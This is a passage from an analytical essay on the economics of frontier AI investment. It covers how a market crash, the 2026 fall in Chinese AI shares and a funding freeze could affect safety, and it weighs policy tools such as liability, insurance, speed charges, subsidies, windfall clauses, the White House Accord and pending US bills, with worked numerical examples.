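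Safety teams might be among the first to lose funding if the market cooled. A lab that needs to cut its budget by 5% can halve a safety programme that takes up 10% of it, without delaying its next model. The studies of airlines and workplaces support this concern, since accidents and injuries tended to rise when companies had less money. However, plentiful money does not protect safety teams either. Investors were eager to fund OpenAI when it disbanded the safety team to which it had promised a fifth of its computing power.

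An indebted lab could respond to a crash by taking more risks. Suppose a lab owes 100 next year and can choose between two plans:

| | What the lab would earn | Average | Shareholders' average share after debts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the next model thoroughly | 90 for certain | 90 | 0 |
| Release it early | 200 with a 30% chance, otherwise nothing | 60 | 30 |

Shareholders prefer the early release because lenders bear most of the loss if it fails. If the lab had no debt, its shareholders would choose the careful plan, which earns more on average. Lenders who expected this could try to take control of the lab first, but they would care about getting their money back, not about the harm a release might do to outsiders.

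If private investors withdrew, governments and armed forces might replace them. A government does not need a quick profit, so it could allow more time for testing. But it may fear a rival country more than a company fears a competitor, and it would probably keep military systems secret. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, secrecy makes it harder for rivals to keep to a safe pace.

### The fall in Chinese AI shares

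China has recently had both an attempt to cool the market and a crash. The STAR 50, an index of leading technology companies listed in Shanghai, rose about 75% between April and June 2026, according to *China's Equity Market Plunges 40% As Chipmakers Lose Half Their Value* (2026). At its peak on June 30, it traded at more than 80 times the companies' expected yearly earnings. It then fell 40% in less than four months, wiping out about $480 billion, according to AsiaOne's *In China, the AI bubble has already burst* (2026). That left it only about 5% above its level before the rally.

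Chinese officials used some of the tools described above. They restricted borrowing and high-frequency trading, and state-backed investors sold shares when prices rose quickly. None of this prevented the boom, perhaps because the government was also encouraging people to put their savings into technology shares. One small investor told Reuters that he had bought shares partly because he believed the government supported companies like the robot-maker Unitree, whose investors included state-backed funds.

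Traders blamed the fall on high prices, tax bills and the threat that the United States and other countries would ban Chinese equipment from their data centres. The companies' earnings still seem to have been rising at the time, because prices fell 40% while the index's ratio of price to past earnings fell further, from nearly 250 to about 100.

The crash will probably make it harder for Chinese technology companies to raise money. Hong Hao, a fund manager in Hong Kong, expects it to stop many of them from listing their shares. Another fund manager, Wang Zhuo, expects a price war among chipmakers, which would give AI developers cheaper computing power.

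Chinese developers show no clear sign yet of slowing down. The steepest falls AsiaOne reports were in the shares of companies that make chips, robots and optical parts. Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, is not in the STAR 50 and can fund research from its other businesses. The Bank of England noted in November that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had continued to improve since July. Many of the best are Chinese, but developers paid for them largely before the crash, so a slowdown might not be visible until 2027. Even then, it would be hard to tell whether a lack of money or American trade restrictions had caused it.

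### A long funding freeze

Byrne Hobart fears that after a crash, investors would refuse to fund AI for a long time. Funding for AI research has dried up before, in the mid-1970s and again around 1990, after researchers promised too much. People in the field call these periods AI winters. For supporters of the benefit thesis, another winter could be the worst result of a crash, because it would delay useful inventions as well as wasteful ones.

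People who see overoptimism as a safety hazard might welcome a cooler market because it would give safety research time to catch up. But that research could lose funding, since many safety researchers work for the labs that would be short of money. Cheap improvements in training methods would also continue. When investors returned, labs could combine several years of these improvements with much larger data centres, and AI might advance so suddenly that there would be little time to study each new system.

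A complete freeze is less likely now than in earlier AI winters, when AI had few paying customers. Without new investors, OpenAI and Anthropic could still use their own revenue to keep working on a smaller scale. A freeze would harm new labs most, including any that hoped to compete by being more careful.

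## Can the money be steered toward safer development?

Governments could make AI projects safer without dampening investors' optimism by raising the cost of dangerous work and the returns on useful inventions and safety research. Nearly all the evidence for such policies comes from mathematical models.

### Why one tax is not enough

Society may get too little innovation, because inventors keep only part of its value, and too much danger, because developers bear only part of the harm. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds a similar pair of failures in one model. Firms may deploy too early to gain the advantage of being first, especially if their technologies are alike, or they may hold back to learn from a rival's experiments. The economist Jan Tinbergen's rule is that a government with two separate targets generally needs at least two policy instruments.

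Suppose investors can choose among three projects that each cost 100.

| Project | Investors' profit | Spillovers | Harm to others | Society's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital software | 5 | 40 | 5 | 40 |
| Tools for testing AI safety | −20 | 40 | 5 | 15 |
| Rushed frontier model | 20 | 40 | 90 | −30 |

Without a policy, well-informed investors fund the hospital software and the rushed model, and society gains 10. A tax of 10 on every AI project makes the hospital software unprofitable but leaves the rushed model profitable, so society loses 30. A tax above 20 stops every project. If the government charged each project for its harm and paid it for its spillovers, investors would fund the hospital software and the testing tools, and society would gain 55.

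This combination still works if investors are somewhat overoptimistic. Investors who overrated every project by 25 would still reject the rushed model, though investors who overrated it by 40 would fund it. But investors who judged accurately would fund the same two good projects, so society would no longer need overoptimism. Overoptimism would then benefit society only if Nye is right to doubt that officials can tell which projects deserve support.

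A general tax on computing power might not reduce the danger. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models labs that divide their computing between performance and safety, where better performance can make safety harder to achieve. If identical labs have to pay more for computing, they use less of it for both. The danger then falls only if having weaker AI improves safety more than the cut in safety work reduces it.

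Suppose a lab has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and a tax leads it to halve the computing it uses for both performance and safety. With one plausible set of numbers in this model, where better performance makes safety only slightly harder, the chance of disaster rises to 11.7%. If better performance makes safety much harder, the chance falls to 8.5%. Nobody knows which case describes frontier AI. Dziuda told UChicago News, in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, that the answer may be to limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain.

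### Liability and insurance

Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm its AI causes even if it took reasonable care. Compulsory insurance helps ensure that there is enough money to pay. The careless lab described earlier had a 10% chance of an accident that would cost other people 100. An insurer that judged this risk correctly would charge at least 10, which would cut the lab's average payback from 13.5 to 3.5 or less, far below the careful lab's 12.

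Insurance also protects against investors who underrate the danger. An investor who put the chance of an accident at 1% would expect the insured careless lab to pay back only 4.85, because the premium depends on the insurer's estimate, not his own. However, labs would look for the cheapest insurer, which might be the one that underrated the danger most. Insurers also have no record of AI catastrophes to base premiums on.

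The largest losses would exceed what any lab or insurer could pay. If a disaster would cost $10 trillion and a lab is worth $1.5 trillion, a 1% chance of the lab causing that disaster means $100 billion in expected harm, but the expected loss to the lab's owners is only $15 billion.

Tan calculates how much liability would stop rivals from deploying AGI too early. If the slower side gets nothing, each side deploys once AGI is worth more than:

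(*I* + (1 − *π*)*L*) / *π*

Here *I* is the cost of deployment, *π* is the chance that the AI is safe, and *L* is the liability if it is not. As in the earlier example, suppose deployment costs 10, AGI has an 80% chance of being safe, and a disaster costs each side 200.

| Liability | Value of AGI at which each side deploys |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5 |
| 100 | 37.5 |
| 200 | 62.5 |
| 400 | 112.5 |

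Deployment benefits the two sides together only if AGI is worth at least 112.5. The liability therefore has to be 400, twice what a disaster costs one side, to make waiting worthwhile whenever AGI is worth less than 112.5. Tan concedes that no company or government could put up twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but points out that smaller liabilities still delay deployment. These are most useful against disasters that society would survive.

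Nobody could collect the money after an extinction, so Tan wants developers to deposit it beforehand and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a disaster follows. The deposit could be smaller than the formula implies, because the formula assumes that developers lose the money only if the AI is unsafe. If forfeiture were certain, a deposit of 80 would deter an uncertified release as strongly as a liability of 400 does in the table. The scheme would then depend on whether certifiers can recognize a dangerous system. A developer that expected to dominate its rivals might also be willing to lose the deposit.

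### A charge on speed

Governments could charge labs for the danger they add by speeding up. In Gan's main scenario, arriving a month sooner is worth about 2.75% of a racing lab's expected value, mostly because it raises the odds of winning the prize. Gan does not model a charge, but the equations imply that three labs would slow to the pace of the common rule if each paid about 2.7% of its value for every month saved. For a lab worth $1.5 trillion, that is about $40 billion per month saved. If the danger at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the charge falls to about $7 billion.

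Officials would therefore need a good estimate of the danger. They would also have to measure how much computing a lab uses to make AI more capable, and labs could disguise that computing as safety research or service to customers. If investors overrated the prize, labs would gain more from speed than officials had assumed, so the charge would be too low.

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes a voluntary scheme in which an independent body would help labs share computing power and data, charge them for the added risk, and spend the money on safety research. For example, if each month of research makes AI 0.5 percentage points more likely to be safe, a deal that brings deployment forward by two months adds 1 percentage point of risk. If a disaster would cost $10 trillion, the fee would be 1% of that, or $100 billion.

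Labs would pay the charge only if they gained more than that from sharing. If they declined, the body would add no danger, but the labs would continue racing without paying. The proposal also fails if the research it funds makes AI more capable as well as safer. For example, a method that makes models follow instructions more reliably also makes them better products, so the fund could accelerate the race.

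### Subsidies for safety

Jensen and colleagues find that giving cheap computing to the most careful lab can backfire. A small subsidy may lead the lab to spend more on performance as well as safety, and the extra performance can do more harm than the extra safety prevents. In their model, this often happens when the lab is only somewhat more careful than its rivals.

A very large subsidy to one lab works better. Once its rivals can hardly compete, the lab can stop worrying about speed and spend heavily on safety. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy could make disaster as unlikely as the government wished. But the government would have to choose the right lab and trust it with a near-monopoly.

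Paying only for safety research is less risky, though labs may respond by speeding up. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if labs kept the same speed. Because they speed up, the chance still falls, but only to 66%. Subsidies also have an advantage over taxes if officials misjudge the danger. Jensen and colleagues cite a model by Han and others in which both policies can reduce risk, but only taxes can suppress too much innovation.

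### Sharing the windfall

Under a windfall clause, labs promise to give away much of any extremely large profit from AI. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed this in 2020, mainly as a way to share the benefits fairly. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) shows that the clause could also reduce danger, because labs have less reason to cut corners if winning is worth less and losing hurts less.

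The table applies the model by Armstrong and colleagues to two labs that know each other's capabilities, in the case where the chance of disaster was 52%. It assumes that each lab values a dollar given to good causes, whether by itself or its rival, half as much as a dollar of its own profit, and places no value on its rival's profit.

| Share of the windfall promised | Chance of disaster | Average payoff to each lab |
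|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 0.24 |
| 50% | 38% | 0.31 |
| 90% | 12% | 0.44 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.50 |

Both labs do better by promising to give away the whole prize, because they value a prize they give away more than one they will probably never receive. A contract could be written to take effect only once every competitor had signed, so that no lab risked being the only one bound. But if labs didn't care about the causes receiving the money, the promise would not make them more careful.

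Sharing AGI's value with the rival could also keep both sides from deploying it too early. In Tan's example, the slower side would need at least 44% of the value for this to work.

Windfall clauses would also discourage the most optimistic investors more than others. Suppose a lab will be worth $20 trillion if it succeeds spectacularly and $1 trillion otherwise, and it promises to give away half of any value above $10 trillion. The promise would lower the lab's value by 13% for an investor who puts the chance of spectacular success at 5%, and by 21% for one who puts it at 20%.

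The main doubt is whether labs would keep the promise. Bova and colleagues find that labs in the model rarely want to withdraw after learning who is ahead. Still, a winner might become powerful enough to defy the courts. OpenAI's experience suggests that promises can fail much earlier. The company once capped its investors' profits, but the investors persuaded it to remove the cap before there was any windfall to share.

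### A cautious public developer

A government could build its own AI and put safety before speed. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that this can help in some circumstances, partly because private labs may respond by taking more care. UChicago News reports that Switzerland is pursuing a similar idea.

In the simple race with budgets, money can make development safer if it goes to a cautious lab. With two private labs, the chance of disaster is 15.1%, and a third private lab raises it to 17.8%. If the third lab is instead public and spends only 5% of its budget on speed, the overall chance falls to 14.1%, although the private labs become slightly less careful because they are less likely to win.

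If the public lab also shares its success, so that each private lab gets half the usual prize when the public lab wins, the private labs take more care and the danger falls to 13.0%. The benefit in this example is modest because the public lab is slow and usually loses. Officials might also abandon caution if they feared that another country would succeed first.

### A common limit on speed

The common rule in Gan's model reduces danger more than any other policy Gan tests, but it delays development by more than four years. If governments would accept a delay of no more than 12 months, the best rule would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47%.

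The limit has to bind every lab. The danger falls to 52% if all three labs cut capability research from 50% of their computing to 10%, but only to 68% if one lab does so alone. A voluntary agreement would not hold in the model, because each lab would gain by breaking it.

Inspectors could check how labs use their computing power, though Tan warns that such monitoring can reduce risk at one stage of a race and increase it at another. A leader that knows its rival is years behind can wait, but a laggard that learns the leader is nearly finished may rush out an unsafe system. Tan therefore recommends both monitoring labs and giving the loser a share of the prize.

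Gan also finds that, even without a limit, labs would slow to the common pace if they all published their capability findings immediately, because none could then get ahead. In practice, they would probably delay publication or keep some research secret, and foreign rivals could use whatever they published. Investors would also have less reason to pay for discoveries that competitors got for free.

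### The White House Accord

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The accord calls for each company to have internal safety controls, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The companies have until December 31 to hire auditors, and until January to set standards for the controls and arrange board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The accord is nonbinding (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*).

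Gan argues that the accord will not slow the race, because it has no penalties and leaves each lab free to choose its speed. A lab still gains as much from arriving early. Audits might make labs spend more on safety, but racing labs in the model remained dangerous even when they spent five times as much.

This is a good argument about the incentive to race, but Gan does not model what auditors do. An auditor who found a serious fault might persuade a board to delay a release, much as OpenAI's own tests led it to shelve a model. The accord does not require companies to publish their audits, so investors may never learn which labs did badly. If investors believed the auditors, publishing at least the main findings would help careful labs raise money more cheaply.

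Investors already face some risk that the government will stop a release. In June 2026 it effectively took two Anthropic models off the market until the company had strengthened their security, according to Fortune (2026). In August the White House talked with the largest companies about a voluntary framework for evaluating models but did not publish it, so investors cannot easily reward a lab for meeting the framework's standards.

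### Three bills in Congress

Congress is considering three bills that would go further, though none had become law by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). None would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Main difference | What changes for an investor |
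|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | No binding federal safety standards | A finished model might occasionally earn nothing because the government blocks it |
| MONITOR Act | Labs need approval before they release an advanced model | Every new model's revenue depends on passing a review |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators work inside labs, developers are liable for some harms, and the government can limit how fast capabilities grow | Carelessness costs more, and extra money may no longer buy extra speed |

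The power to block models steers money toward safer development only if officials use it often enough and can tell careful labs from careless ones. Suppose a new model would earn $10 billion, and thorough testing costs $1 billion. If officials block 5% of untested models and 1% of tested ones, an untested model earns $9.5 billion on average and a tested one earns $8.9 billion after the cost of testing. If they block 30% of untested models and 5% of tested ones, testing becomes the better choice, because the averages change to $7 billion without it and $8.5 billion with it. If they block both kinds equally often, investors have no reason to pay for tests.

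The MONITOR Act would bar labs from releasing an advanced model without a review, so on these numbers it would probably change investors' choices more than the FRONTIER Act. But the review would apply only to release, so labs could still race to build advanced models and use them internally.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to using separate instruments. Its liability rule would make developers pay when their models take unintended actions that harm other people. That would matter most to a company like Google, which has a lot to lose. A smaller lab could still go bankrupt and leave its victims unpaid, unless Congress also required insurance or a deposit. The act would also let officials limit capability growth, which would resemble Gan's common rule if they applied the limits to every lab. However, most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start, the length of the whole race in Gan's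 main scenario.

### Objections to steering

Rules can protect large companies from new competitors. If compliance cost $100 million a year, it would take about 0.15% of Anthropic's current annual revenue rate, but half the revenue of a start-up earning $200 million. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller labs were unhappy with the August framework. Large companies may also try to weaken the rules. Anthropic circulated a draft bill, and *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that it is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and favours the company's business more than safety.

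Congress could reduce the burden by requiring less of small developers, as the July version of the FRONTIER Act did (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). Protecting incumbents is also less clearly bad in a dangerous race, because in most of the models fewer labs are safer, though customers might pay more. And a lab can support regulation without trying to exclude rivals. Bueno de Mesquita argues that labs may want common rules because they could then take more care without falling behind.

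Officials may also misjudge the danger, and if they overestimate it, they could delay valuable inventions for nothing. Tan replies that it is better to be too cautious, because society can recover from a delay but not from extinction. Most lost income can be made up later, but some people could die waiting for a delayed treatment. The possibility of error is a reason to prefer policies that do little harm if the danger turns out to be small, such as subsidies for safety research and a windfall clause that applies only to enormous profits.

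Finally, strict rules in one country could move development to another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that governments may hesitate to require precautions that slow their own companies if other countries do not. A government can partly avoid this by applying its rules to every AI system sold in its market, wherever the developer is based. A foreign lab that wanted American customers would then face the same costs as an American one. But such rules would not restrain a lab that worked for its own government or did not need those customers.

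An international agreement could cover such labs. Jensen and colleagues describe a proposal by Stafford and Trager, based on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which the leader shares some of its technology with a laggard that agrees to leave the race. The leader gains only if the laggard is far enough behind, so the deal becomes harder to reach as the laggard catches up.
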